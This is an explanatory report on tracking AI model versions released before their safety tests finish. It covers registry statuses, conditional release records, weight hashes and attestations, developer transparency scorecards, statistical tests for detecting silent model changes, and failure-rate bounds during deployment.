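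SageMaker ties its approval status more closely to deployment. A version can be `PendingManualApproval`, `Approved` or `Rejected`. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that approval can start deployment automatically for companies that use AWS's project templates. A person can change the status, or a script can change it based on a test result. But a script that approves a version when every recorded result is a pass will approve version 12, because an unfinished test has no recorded result.

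| Field | What it records | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| MLflow validation tag | Whatever the team writes | None, unless the team builds a gate that reads it |
| MLflow or Databricks alias | Which version a name points to | Programs using the name load that version next time |
| Databricks `READY` status | The files are complete | Databricks won't serve a version without it |
| SageMaker approval status | Pending, approved or rejected | With AWS's templates, approval starts deployment |
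| SageMaker lifecycle status | A stage and a status that the company can define | AWS limits who may set it; the company has to connect it to deployment |

### No status for "live, tests outstanding"

None of SageMaker's three approval values fits the Monday launch. The company could mark version 12 `Approved`, or leave it as `PendingManualApproval` and deploy it some other way. These choices have different consequences if the biology study later goes badly.

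If the company marks version 12 `Approved`, the templates deploy it, but the registry shows the same value as for a fully tested version, so nobody can tell from it that tests are outstanding. The company can't set the version back to pending after launch, because AWS's list of valid changes includes none that lead back to `PendingManualApproval`. But when the bad result arrives and someone changes `Approved` to `Rejected`, the templates automatically deploy the latest version that is still approved.

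If the company leaves the version pending and deploys it outside the templates, the label is accurate. AWS doesn't specify in these instructions whether SageMaker would block such a deployment, but a team could copy the weights to other servers either way. When the bad result arrives, someone changes the status from pending to `Rejected`. AWS lists "No action" for that change, so version 12 keeps serving customers until someone takes it down manually. A company with only these three values therefore has to choose between an accurate record and an automatic recall.

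The automatic recall can move customers to another version that hasn't finished testing. Rejecting a version moves every customer to the latest approved one, and if the company launched version 11 in the same way, version 11 is also marked `Approved` with tests outstanding.

AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Registry now supports defining machine learning model lifecycle stages* (November 2024) introduced a second, more flexible field, which holds a stage, such as "QA" or "Production", and a status within that stage. AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* lists ready-made statuses including `InProgress`, `OnHold` and `Retired`, none of which means "live with tests outstanding", but companies can define their own. AWS's *ModelLifeCycle* allows any status of up to 63 letters, digits and hyphens that starts and ends with a letter or digit, so "Conditional" is valid. It also allows a description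 of up to 1,024 characters, which is enough to summarize the terms of a release, but a program can't easily enforce a deadline written as free text.

AWS's *Staging Construct for your Model Lifecycle* describes how an administrator can restrict which roles may set which status in the custom stages, so that only the head of safety, for example, can mark a version "Production, Conditional". AWS also keeps a history of status changes and can notify other software when one happens. These features stop a data scientist from approving their own version. AWS advertises the stages as a way to make sure that only approved models reach production, but they don't take a version offline when its deadline passes, because that doesn't change the status and so triggers no notification. The company needs a separate job that checks the dates every day.

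Custom labels also have to match the names in the permission policy exactly. AWS's example policy for data scientists describes a stage called "QA", but the code below the description uses "Staging". If a company copied the code and named its stage "QA", the permission wouldn't apply to that stage.

### A fuller record

A status of "conditional" means that the release has terms, and the record has to include them. The record should also have enough detail to satisfy positive recall, an old factory rule that required a firm to be able to find and retrieve anything it used before inspection. The table shows an invented record for version 12 on launch day.

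| Field | Entry on 2 March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Version | 12, released as "model-2026-03-02" |
| Weight hash | A fingerprint of the weight files, beginning 9f3c |
| Configuration | System prompt 31, filter set 8, 16-bit precision |
| Tests finished on version 12 | Refusals; resistance to persuasion; honesty about its own work |
| Tests finished on another version | Hacking, on the checkpoint of 13 February |
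| Tests outstanding | Repeat of the hacking test, due 9 March; long computer tasks, due 13 March; biology study, due 20 March |
| Threshold for the biology study | Clear the version if the whole 95% interval for the model's help is below 25 percentage points |
| Permitted users | Customers of the company's hosted service |
| Approver | Head of safety, with a written reason for launching early |
| Expiry | 30 March 2026, at noon |
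| Action on expiry | Return customers to version 11 and shut down every other copy |

A safety result applies to a particular combination of weights and configuration, so the configuration needs its own entry. It includes the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and the filters. For example, version 12 with filter set 8 may refuse a request that version 12 without filters would answer.

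The expiry date is useful only with a default action. If the record had only a deadline, someone would get a reminder on 30 March, the biology team would ask for two more weeks, and the version would stay in use because nobody had decided anything. With a default action, the version goes offline unless the approver signs an extension, so the person who wants more time has to make the case for it.

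The threshold can reveal problems with a test before launch. Suppose the company plans to test 20 novices with the model's help and 20 without it, and expects about 7 of the unaided group to succeed. Even if 7 of the aided group also succeeded, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups would extend to about 30 percentage points, above the limit of 25. The company could clear version 12 only if the aided novices did worse than the unaided ones. With 100 people in each group, the interval would be about 14 points either way, and the study could give a useful answer. Anyone filling in the threshold field on 2 March could have seen from this arithmetic that the biology study was too small.

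### Version 12 from pending to withdrawn

The company needs only four states for the version as a whole. A *pending* version has no customers. A *conditional* version is in use on recorded terms. A *cleared* version has met the threshold on every required test, using its own weights. Nobody may serve a *withdrawn* version. A version can go from pending to any other state, and from conditional to cleared or withdrawn. A cleared version can become withdrawn if new evidence turns up. No live version goes back to pending, because that would hide that customers have used it.

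On Friday 27 February, an engineer registers version 12. The registry calculates the weight hash and sets the status to pending, and the release gate blocks any customer alias from pointing to it. On Monday, the head of safety signs the record. The gate checks that no field is empty, changes the status to conditional, and allows "model-latest" to move from version 11 to version 12.

The hacking team repeats its test on version 12 and on 9 March reports a score below the threshold. The long computer tasks finish on 13 March, and their score is also below the threshold. The version remains conditional because the biology study is still running. On 20 March the biology team reports an inconclusive result, with an interval from about −10 to +50 points, so the company can't clear the version. The head of safety orders a larger study and declines to extend the release while that study runs.

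At noon on 30 March, the release expires, and the company has to find every place where version 12 is running. An endpoint is an address at which a server answers requests with a model. If the company keeps a table of its live endpoints, with the hash of the weights that each has loaded, this query finds them:

```sql
SELECT e.endpoint, e.requested_as, r.version, r.expires_on,
       e.config_hash = r.config_hash AS config_matches
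FROM live_endpoints AS e
JOIN release_records AS r
  ON e.weights_hash = r.weights_hash
WHERE r.status = 'conditional';
```

The query matches the weights on each server to the release records and keeps the servers whose version is still conditional. In the example it returns three:

| Endpoint | Requested as | Version | Expires | Configuration matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main service | "model-latest" | 12 | 30 March | Yes |
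| Dedicated server for a bank | Version 12 | 12 | 30 March | Yes |
| Overnight research job | Version 12 | 12 | 30 March | No |

Moving the alias back to version 11 recalls version 12 only from the main service, and even there a server that has already loaded version 12 may keep it in memory until it reloads. The bank's server and the research job both load version 12 by number, so they would keep using it after the alias moved. Someone has also been running the research job without the filters that the head of safety approved.

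If an engineer changes version 12 to withdrawn before shutting down the bank's server, the query returns no rows even though the server is still running, because it searches only for conditional versions. Once the status has changed, the query has to search for withdrawn versions as well, and the recall is finished when it returns no rows.

The query uses the weight hash instead of the version number because copies of the same version can have different numbers. In MLflow, an engineer can copy a version from a testing model into a production model, where it gets a new number. Later changes to the original's tags don't appear on the copy. Both have the same hash as long as their files are identical.

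A company using SageMaker has to build part of this itself. AWS's *Invoke ModelLifeCycle using the Amazon CLI examples* gives a command that searches for model versions by lifecycle stage, and others that retrieve the history of status changes. The search lists versions but not the endpoints that serve them, so the company has to link the two when it deploys. Any such list covers only servers the company knows about, so it will omit downloaded weights and any partner's servers that the partner doesn't report.

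### Tying a test result to the weights

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256. The version records in MLflow's guide contain a path to the model's files but no hash of them, so if someone overwrote the files at that path, the registry would still list them as version 12.

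The hash identifies stored data, so splitting the same weights into a different set of files changes the file hashes even though the model behaves as before. Quantizing the weights also changes the hash, and may change the behaviour slightly, so the query above would miss a quantized copy of version 12. The company should therefore record a hash for every converted copy, and also query for endpoints whose weights match no record.

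An attestation is a signed statement, used here to tie a test result to a hash. For the repeat of the hacking test, the evaluator records the test name, the hash of the weights, the configuration, the date and the score, then signs the statement with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. The release gate can calculate the hash of the weights awaiting deployment and compare it with the hash in the statement. The hacking result of 13 February would fail this comparison because it contains the hash of the checkpoint.

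A bill of materials lists a product's components. Software makers use one to find every product affected by a flaw in a shared component. An AI bill of materials for version 12 would list the weights, training data, system prompt, filters and serving software, each with its own version or hash. If the larger biology study showed that the model's knowledge came from one collection of papers, the company could check the lists for its other versions to find every one trained on those papers.

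*Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, proposes linking such lists to model cards. Developers would give each AI safety hazard a public identifier, much as the security industry numbers software flaws, and their cards would list the hazards they had fixed. The paper also recommends hashes or signatures at several points in a dataset's history to expose tampering. These are proposals, and the standards for tracing data were unfinished when the paper was written. A release gate also can't check prose, and the paper observes that published system cards still consist mostly of human-written text.

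A valid signature shows which key signed a statement and that nobody has edited the statement since, but not that the evaluator designed the test well or reported the score honestly. An outside evaluator who used the model through the developer's servers never handled the weights, so the hash in the attestation is whatever the developer supplied. A developer could also collect five attestations for the same test and show only the best. The date is also only the signer's claim unless an independent service has timestamped the statement.

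A matching hash at the gate also shows only what the company was about to deploy, so somebody has to check the server again to know what it is running a week later. The main benefit of a developer signing its own results is a record that it can't rewrite without anyone noticing. If the developer also has the statement timestamped, it would have difficulty claiming in June that it had finished a test in February.

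### Pre-release versions in public reports

The fuller record described above is internal, but public reports would need some of the same fields. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for public evaluation results. Its checklist covers whether the evaluators tested earlier versions without reporting the results, whether the published results come from a version other than the released one, and what caveats apply if someone cites them in a model card. It also covers how the tested setup differs from the deployed system and which decisions depend on the results. For version 12, the company would have to disclose that the hacking score at launch came from a checkpoint two weeks older than the release.

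Most of these questions still exist only as a checklist. Reuel and colleagues built a platform that held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 4 June 2026, but they implemented only the items that evaluators were likely to have published already. Its record of each model has fields for the model's name, developer and hosting service. It has no dedicated field for a weight hash, though contributors could include one in the free-form details. The platform does have a field for a similar fingerprint, a checksum, of the detailed results file. A reader can therefore check whether anyone has altered the results, but not which weights produced them.

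The `lifecycle_status` field is meant to record whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, out of date or replaced, so it isn't the missing release status its name suggests. Nobody had filled it in for any benchmark, but that is weak evidence of reluctance because the field is new and the platform's existing sources don't supply it. Developers also leave out settings they must know, which is stronger evidence. For the 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, and developers had supplied none.

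The platform also merges models that a release record has to keep separate. Its matching software ignores certain endings in model names, so results for quantized copies appear under the model they came from, although each row keeps the original name. This makes scattered scores easier to compare. The same rule would be a mistake in a release gate, because a test of the full-precision weights would count for a quantized copy that nobody had tested.

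## Can outsiders tell which version they are using and whether it was tested?

Customers and researchers can't query a developer's registry, so they rely on the name of the model they requested, sometimes a version identifier in the response, and whatever the developer publishes about its tests. They can usually learn from these that the developer tests its models, and they can often request the same version twice, but they can't confirm that the version they are using is the one described in the safety report.

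The main evidence comes from *Silent Updates*, in which Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model developers and seven hosting companies. A silent update is a change to a deployed system's behaviour that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. A developer can make one without changing the model's weights, for example by sending more requests to a cheaper model. Users would at most notice that the answers had changed.

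### What the scorecard found

Abraham and Bucknall asked 29 questions about each developer, such as whether customers can request a version that won't change, whether the changelog covers behaviour as well as launches, and whether the safety report names the exact version tested. Four other questions applied only to hosts. They used only public evidence: documentation, terms of service, archived web pages, and ordinary responses from each company's API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests.

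One person scored the companies. A co-author then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, supported the scores, but did not rescore the companies. That check would catch an unsupported score, but it is less likely to catch an error if both of them read a question too strictly. When every company scored zero on a question, they searched specifically for a counterexample, which makes the zeros below more credible.

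| Property | Developers |
|---|---|
| Uses versioned or dated identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Publishes safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can use to fix the version | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot in its safety report | 1 of 9, in part |
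| Lets outsiders match a response to the evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a particular version | 0 of 9 |
| Permits outside benchmarking in its terms | 3 of 9 |

Most of these developers publish real safety results, so the zeros aren't evidence that they don't test. But outsiders have no way to connect those results to the model they are using.

The total scores are less informative because they include points for things like the length of notice before a model is retired. The average was 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, even though it didn't earn the point for naming the tested snapshot. Cohere earned a slightly higher percentage of the points available to it than OpenAI did (62.9% against 62.2%), although Cohere's terms forbid customers to benchmark its models.

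Eight of the nine developers keep a changelog, but mostly to record launches and prices. Three or four document changes in the behaviour of existing versions (the paper gives both figures), and only two flag changes relevant to safety. Chatbot users learn even less than programmers do, because none of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot runs.

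Researchers have long asked for better version records. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave developers credit for guaranteeing that the model behind a version number doesn't change, and for publishing a changelog that a technical reader can follow. Many developers now meet at least part of that standard. The scorecard also covers whether anyone tested the numbered version.

Only Anthropic earned partial credit for naming the tested snapshot. Its *Model IDs and versioning* explains that an identifier such as "claude-opus-4-7" always refers to the same weights, even though it contains no date. Anthropic may still change the software around the model, including the request router and the safety classifiers, and warns that this occasionally alters behaviour slightly. A safety result may therefore no longer hold after Anthropic replaces a classifier, even though the identifier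 stays the same.

A model's behavior can also depend on which company hosts it. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies default content filters that OpenAI's API does not, so the same GPT-5 snapshot may answer a request through one service and refuse it through the other. Testers who publish a safety score for "GPT-5" would need to say which service they used.

### Following GPT-5 from its system card to the API

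Abraham and Bucknall call the link between a safety report and the version users are served a chain of custody. They looked for three things in the latest safety document from each of nine developers: a unique identifier for the tested version, continued access to that version through the API, and enough detail about the methods for someone else to repeat the tests. None of the developers had a complete chain.

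GPT-5 is a good example because OpenAI documented it at length. Suppose an auditor wants to check one of its published safety scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* calls the fast model "gpt-5-main" and the slower reasoning model "gpt-5-thinking", and says developers can use the thinking model directly through the API. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the model's page for developers, lists an alias, "gpt-5", and a single dated snapshot, "gpt-5-2025-08-07".

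The snapshot "gpt-5-2025-08-07" is probably the released version of "gpt-5-thinking", because the API offers the thinking model, the page lists only one snapshot, and its date is the day OpenAI launched GPT-5. But the system card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores, so the auditor can't confirm that they came from this one. OpenAI could have run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before the launch.

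Naming the snapshot in the card would solve only part of the problem. The response to an auditor's request includes a model name, but OpenAI supplies that name, and the auditor has no public way to check it against the weights, system prompt and classifiers in use. OpenAI's usage policies also apply to the whole service, so the auditor can't tell which edition of the policies governed the tested version.

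The fast model is harder to trace. Its nearest equivalent in the API is "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* marks as deprecated and lists without a dated snapshot. In *Feature Request*, a user on OpenAI's forum asked for a snapshot whose behaviour "won't change out from under published results". ChatGPT also has a router that picks a model for each message, and OpenAI trains it continuously on signals such as users switching models. The mix of models a ChatGPT user gets can therefore change even if none of the models do.

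Auditors also have limited time to rerun the tests. According to *GPT-5*, a third-party page last checked on 8 September 2026, OpenAI plans to shut down "gpt-5-2025-08-07" on 11 December 2026. After that, outsiders won't be able to repeat a test on it through OpenAI's API.

### Names that move and names that stay

A developer can change the model behind a name without changing the name. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the Chinese company moved "deepseek-chat" through ten versions between May 2024 and December 2025, including two moves a week apart, on 22 and 29 September 2025. An evaluator who tested "deepseek-chat" from 19 September to 2 October would have combined results from three models under one name.

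DeepSeek published the version and date of each of these updates, so a customer who reads the log can work out which version answered on a given day. But software that requested "deepseek-chat" got each new version automatically, and no entry in the log shows whether DeepSeek had finished its safety tests.

A name that looks like a version number can also point to different models over time. Customers who requested "deepseek-v4-flash" got a preview model in April 2026 and a retrained one from 31 July. On 10 September DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek reports that the July model scored 76.7 on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, and that V4.1 Flash scored 88.1. It is unclear from the log whether the company ran both tests with the same settings, but the scores suggest that customers who kept requesting the same name got a model that was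 better at hacking.

By contrast, the hosting company Replicate gives each model version a 64-character identifier and returns it with every result. Replicate's *Model versions* explains that when a model's author retrains it, fixes a bug or updates software it depends on, the change becomes a new version, so people using the old one aren't disrupted. An evaluator who records the identifier can later request the identical version. Abraham and Bucknall, who describe the identifier as a content hash, found no other company in their sample that offered an equivalent.

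This arrangement doesn't cover Replicate's more than 100 "official" models, including Google's Veo 3 and Meta's Llama 3 70B, which customers request without a version. Replicate's *Official models* promises a "stable API", meaning that the format of requests and answers won't change, but the company still updates the models themselves to the latest version. Replicate's API also includes a command for deleting a version, and a customer who sees only an identifier and an answer has to trust that Replicate ran the right files. Even so, Replicate's system shows that a commercial host can give every change its own fixed identifier.

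Developers also use different naming conventions. An undated Anthropic identifier from the Claude 4.6 generation or later always refers to the same version, while an undated DeepSeek name moves to new versions. Anthropic's older models also had aliases that moved. *The next generation of Claude Models* says that Anthropic typically moved them within a week of a new release, so customers couldn't know the day in advance. OpenAI's *Models* lists GPT-6 Astra under the undated name "gpt-6-astra" without indicating whether the name can move. In May 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in both ChatGPT and the API, and kept the name.

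### What "preview" and "latest" promise

The definitions of labels such as "preview" mainly cover how long a version will last and whether a business should rely on it. They don't cover whether testing is finished, although the labels may sound like a warning about that.

| Label | What the provider promises | Can the model behind it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Google "stable" | A specific model, suitable for most products | "Usually" not |
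| Google "preview" | A model that businesses may use, perhaps with tighter usage limits and at least two weeks' notice of deprecation | Not specified |
| Google "latest" | The newest release in a model line, whether stable, preview or experimental | Yes, after two weeks' notice by email |
| Google "experimental" | Early access so that developers can give feedback; usually unsuitable for business use | Yes, and Google may withdraw it |
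| OpenAI dated snapshot | Consistent performance and behaviour | No |
| Anthropic model identifier | Fixed weights | The weights can't, but the surrounding software can |
| DeepSeek "deepseek-flash" | The latest Flash model | Yes |

None of these definitions mentions safety tests. In 2025, Google used the word "preview" to explain why the full technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was not yet available. But Google doesn't promise such a report in its definition, and the definition gives customers no reason to think one is missing.

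Reading Google's model labels as safety ratings would be misleading. In July 2026 Google listed Gemini 3.5 Flash as stable and Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview, although it had based most of its safety case for 3.5 Flash on tests of 3.1 Pro. 3.5 Flash had fewer dangerous-capability tests of its own, so a customer looking for the more completely tested model could not have relied on the stable label to find it.

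A "latest" alias can put an untested or undocumented version into use fastest, because customers get it without doing anything. According to a copy of Google's changelog kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026), Google pointed "gemini-flash-latest" to Gemini 3.5 Flash on the day it released the model. If handyai was right that the model still had no model card a day later, software using the alias had switched to it before users could read any account of the safety tests. Users would have learned from the two weeks' notice Google promises that a change was coming, but not whether the tests were done.

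A version labeled "experimental" can still have a large audience. In September 2025 DeepSeek served V3.2-Exp under both of its main API names, so every customer using those names received it.

Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* includes a table of the stable versions behind its cloud aliases. A provider could add a column for outstanding tests to a table like that. The entry for version 12 in the Monday example might be "biology study outstanding, due 20 March", which would disclose more about the state of testing than any of the labels above.

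### Can outsiders detect a change from the answers?

Outsiders who can't inspect a model's weights can still compare its answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same version can give different answers to the same prompt. A tester therefore has to collect many answers at two times, or from two services, and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

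*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, treats this as a two-sample test, the kind of comparison that a medical trial makes between two groups of patients. *DiFR* (2025), a later paper on verifying hosted models, describes how their method works. The tester gives each pair of answers a similarity score, based on how many positions in the text match. The tester then calculates:

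difference = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If both collections came from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the difference close to zero. If the averages are 0.42, 0.40 and 0.35, the difference is 0.42 + 0.40 − 0.70 = 0.12. To judge whether 0.12 is large, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random collections, repeat this a thousand times, and count how often the difference is at least 0.12.

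*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), by Zhu and colleagues, presents a different test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The tester also generates answers, typically 100, from a trusted copy of the model, then uses that copy to score and rank all the answers, including the API's. If the API is running the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so if its answers keep landing near one end, the model is probably different. The test requires a copy of the model's weights, so it works for open models but not for GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

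An outsider can compare a closed model's answers this week with last week's. *You've Changed* (2025) tests for changes in the text's linguistic features using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

All these tests can raise a false alarm or miss a real change, and reducing one error increases the other unless the tester collects more answers. Suppose a monitoring group asks version 12 the same question 400 times before a suspected change and 400 times after it, and counts the answers that begin with "Certainly". It raises an alarm if chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one it finds less than 5% of the time. If the true rate of "Certainly" answers rises from 30% to 40%, the group has about an 84% chance of noticing. With only 100 answers before and 100 after, the chance falls to about 32%.

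A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for a daily check. Over 30 independent checks, the group would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per check would cut the monthly chance to 3%, but a single check with 400 answers on each side would then detect the real change only about 37% of the time.

A change that affects only some requests is much harder to find. Zhu and colleagues consider a dishonest provider that substitutes another model for some requests. They want test prompts to look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider can't recognise the auditor's requests and send them to the right model. An honest provider that introduces a version gradually creates the same statistical problem. If one request in ten goes to the new version, the overall rate in the example rises only from 30% to 31%, and the group would need about 37,000 answers in each collection,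 instead of 400, for the same chance of noticing the change.

Even a reliable alarm would show only that something had changed. The cause might be new weights, a new filter or lower numerical precision. When a model with a fixed identifier starts to behave differently, Anthropic tells customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely explanation. The model's answers can't show whether, or how thoroughly, the developer tested the new arrangement. The absence of an alarm isn't evidence of testing either. Version 12 could answer consistently every day from 2 March while its biology study was still running.

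Developers could make these tests more useful by publishing a large sample of answers from the version they evaluated, with the prompts and settings. Outsiders could then compare the served model with the tested one instead of with last week's served model. They would have to trust that the sample was genuine, and the two models could match on ordinary prompts but still differ on rare, dangerous ones. *DiFR* describes a stricter comparison in which both sides use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. This makes the output nearly predictable, so a substitution is much harder to hide, but the provider has to cooperate more.

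Outsiders may also need permission to benchmark a model. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms. Cohere bans it explicitly. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, restrict the use of their services to build competing products, in language that could plausibly extend to benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a university. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking by researchers and auditors. To qualify, they might have to disclose their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial purpose.

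### Which changes should developers have to disclose?

Outsiders would have less to detect if developers had to report changes. Existing rules tend to require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that are more specific.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
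| Drift | A measurable change in answers across a large set of prompts, even though the identifier is the same | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, tools, routing, computing budget or similar parts | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger would be the easiest to enforce because a developer knows when it has replaced a classifier and doesn't need to measure anything before disclosing the change. This trigger would also cover many of the changes that a fixed model identifier hides. But a company that adjusts its filters every day would publish hundreds of entries a year, and readers might miss the few that matter.

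The capability trigger is partly circular, because a developer has to run part of the evaluation to find out whether it must repeat the whole thing. Someone would have to require a short set of tests after every change, since a developer that ran none would never learn that it had to repeat the evaluation.

Abraham and Bucknall leave the thresholds open. Comparing each new version with the last fully evaluated one is better than comparing it with the previous release, because small changes can add up. Suppose a developer has to test again when refusals shift by 5 percentage points, and each weekly update lowers them by 2 points. If the developer compares each version with the previous week's, it never reaches the limit. If it uses the last fully evaluated version instead, the shift reaches 6 points in the third week and the developer has to test again.

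Developers could also game the tests. If the safety prompts are fixed and known, a developer can keep refusals steady on those prompts while refusals on other prompts fall. This can happen unintentionally if the developer checks every update against the same list. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving trusted outsiders a secret set, which they expect to reduce the problem but not remove it. They also acknowledge that the triggers suit hosted models better than downloadable ones, which other people can modify after release.

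A more basic gap for conditional releases is that the proposal's triggers respond to changes in a system already in use, and none requires a developer to list unfinished tests at launch. The capability trigger calls for a new evaluation but doesn't set a deadline or specify whether customers may use the changed model in the meantime. The Monday company could log every change to version 12's filters and prompts without disclosing that the biology study was unfinished.

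## What can go wrong while an untested version stays in use?

If version 12 has a fault that the unfinished tests would have caught, users will keep running into it until the company withdraws the version. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the requests per day and by the days in use. The tests were supposed to measure the failure rate. The company doesn't fully control the other two numbers, because deadlines slip, aliases send more traffic to the version, and other companies host it, build on it or copy it.

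### How many failures could a clean result hide?

Suppose the company has run 300 tests on version 12, drawn at random from the kinds of request users send, and none has failed. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of 300 independent passes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same bound.

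Suppose the service handles one million requests a day and the outstanding tests take 21 days. Version 12 would answer 21 million requests in that time, and a 1% failure rate would mean 210,000 failures.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 21 days | Extra for each further week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 210,000 | 70,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
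| 6.3 million | 1 in 2.1 million | 10 | About 3 |

These are upper bounds, and the real number of failures could be zero. But a fault too rare to show up in testing can still reach many people. If it affected one request in 10,000, the 300 tests together would miss it about 97% of the time, and users would run into it about 100 times a day.

The bound fails if the test prompts differ from real requests. Suppose all 300 tests were single questions, but 2% of real requests come late in long conversations where the user keeps pressing for an answer. Version 12 would answer 420,000 of those requests in 21 days, and the tests would give no upper bound on how many went wrong. Testing 300 rewordings of 30 questions also gives weaker evidence than testing 300 different questions.

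The mismatch between test requests and real ones can also make the risk look too large. Many safety tests consist entirely of harmful requests, which few users send. If one real request in 10,000 is harmful, the service receives 2,100 of them in 21 days, and a 1% bound on the failure rate allows 21 failures instead of the 210,000 calculated from all requests. But 21 answers that help someone make a biological weapon would be far worse than 210,000 rude ones, so the company needs a separate calculation for each kind of failure.

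### An outstanding test with no owner

After a launch, the people who were going to finish the tests usually have another model to work on. Each week without an apparent problem makes the missing result look less urgent. But if the model has passed 300 tests without a failure, each of those weeks also adds 70,000 to the number of failures the company can't rule out. A named owner and an expiry date help, but only if somebody takes over when the owner leaves.

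In April 2024 WizardLM, a Microsoft research group, released WizardLM-2, a family of language models with downloadable weights, and then withdrew it. The group explained on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, that it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, such as abusive or offensive text. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the model again. Android Authority reproduced the same statement from the group's X account, dated 16 April.

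About three months later, the group announced a new research paper on its Hugging Face page. The page shows no test result or second release. By May 2025 the team had left Microsoft for the Chinese company Tencent, as Wiggers (2025) reported for TechCrunch in *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history*. Microsoft may have assigned the test to someone else, or finished it and kept the result private. But the withdrawal had probably removed most of the pressure to complete the test, because Microsoft no longer had an official copy in use, even though other people were using copies.

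### When an alias makes the version the default

A company can limit its exposure by making a new version optional. If version 12 receives 5% of requests, or 50,000 a day, a failure rate at the 1% bound would produce 10,500 failures in 21 days. If every customer uses "model-latest" and the company points that alias to version 12, the same rate would produce 210,000 failures. An engineer can make that change in seconds, without any new evidence about the model's safety.

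Hosting companies can switch customers to a model they did not choose. Abraham and Bucknall found that Groq automatically redirects requests for older Llama models to newer variants. A business that tested its product with the older model could therefore end up using a newer one that it has not tested for that purpose, and that perhaps nobody else has either.

The default also becomes harder to reverse over time. Customers rewrite their prompts to suit the new version, and the developer eventually shuts down the old one to free up its servers. By the time a bad evaluation result arrives, going back may break products that worked well on the untested version.

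### Other companies' servers and products

A model version can stay available elsewhere after its developer stops offering it. The best evidence comes from ordinary retirements, such as that of Claude 3 Haiku, which stayed on Amazon's Bedrock for 143 days after Anthropic retired it. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that the 143-day figure applies to only 11 AWS regions (separate groups of data centres). AWS scheduled the model to run longer in six others.

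| Model | Retired by its developer | End date on Bedrock | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, 11 regions | 20 April 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 143 days |
| Claude 3 Haiku, five more regions | 20 April 2026 | 13 November 2026 | 207 days |
| Claude 3 Haiku, one Canadian region | 20 April 2026 | 27 November 2026 | 221 days |
| Cohere command-r-03-2024 | 15 September 2025 | 19 August 2026 | 338 days |

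Cohere's model lasted longest. AWS didn't give it "Legacy" status until 19 February 2026, five months after Cohere had stopped serving it. That status warns customers that a model will be retired. According to Abraham and Bucknall, nobody published a notice to explain the difference.

None of these models was awaiting a safety test, so the gaps show only that a model can stay available on other platforms after its developer withdraws it. A safety recall would probably be faster. AWS promises customers at least six months between a Legacy notice and the end of service, and the model's developer sets the price in the later part of that period, which suggests that developers accept much of the delay. AWS's retirement rules contain no timetable for an urgent safety withdrawal, although its contracts with developers may.

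Even a small host can add a lot of exposure if it is slow to replace a version. Suppose one serves 100,000 requests a day, a tenth of the Monday company's traffic, and keeps version 12 for 143 days. It would answer 14.3 million requests, with up to 143,000 failures under the 1% bound. That is about two-thirds as many as the company's own service could have in 21 days.

Customers may also have built their own models on the version. AWS stops new fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples) once a model becomes Legacy, but a customer who fine-tuned it earlier can keep running their fine-tuned model and create new deployments of it. A fault in the original could therefore enter a new product after customers had been told to stop using the original.

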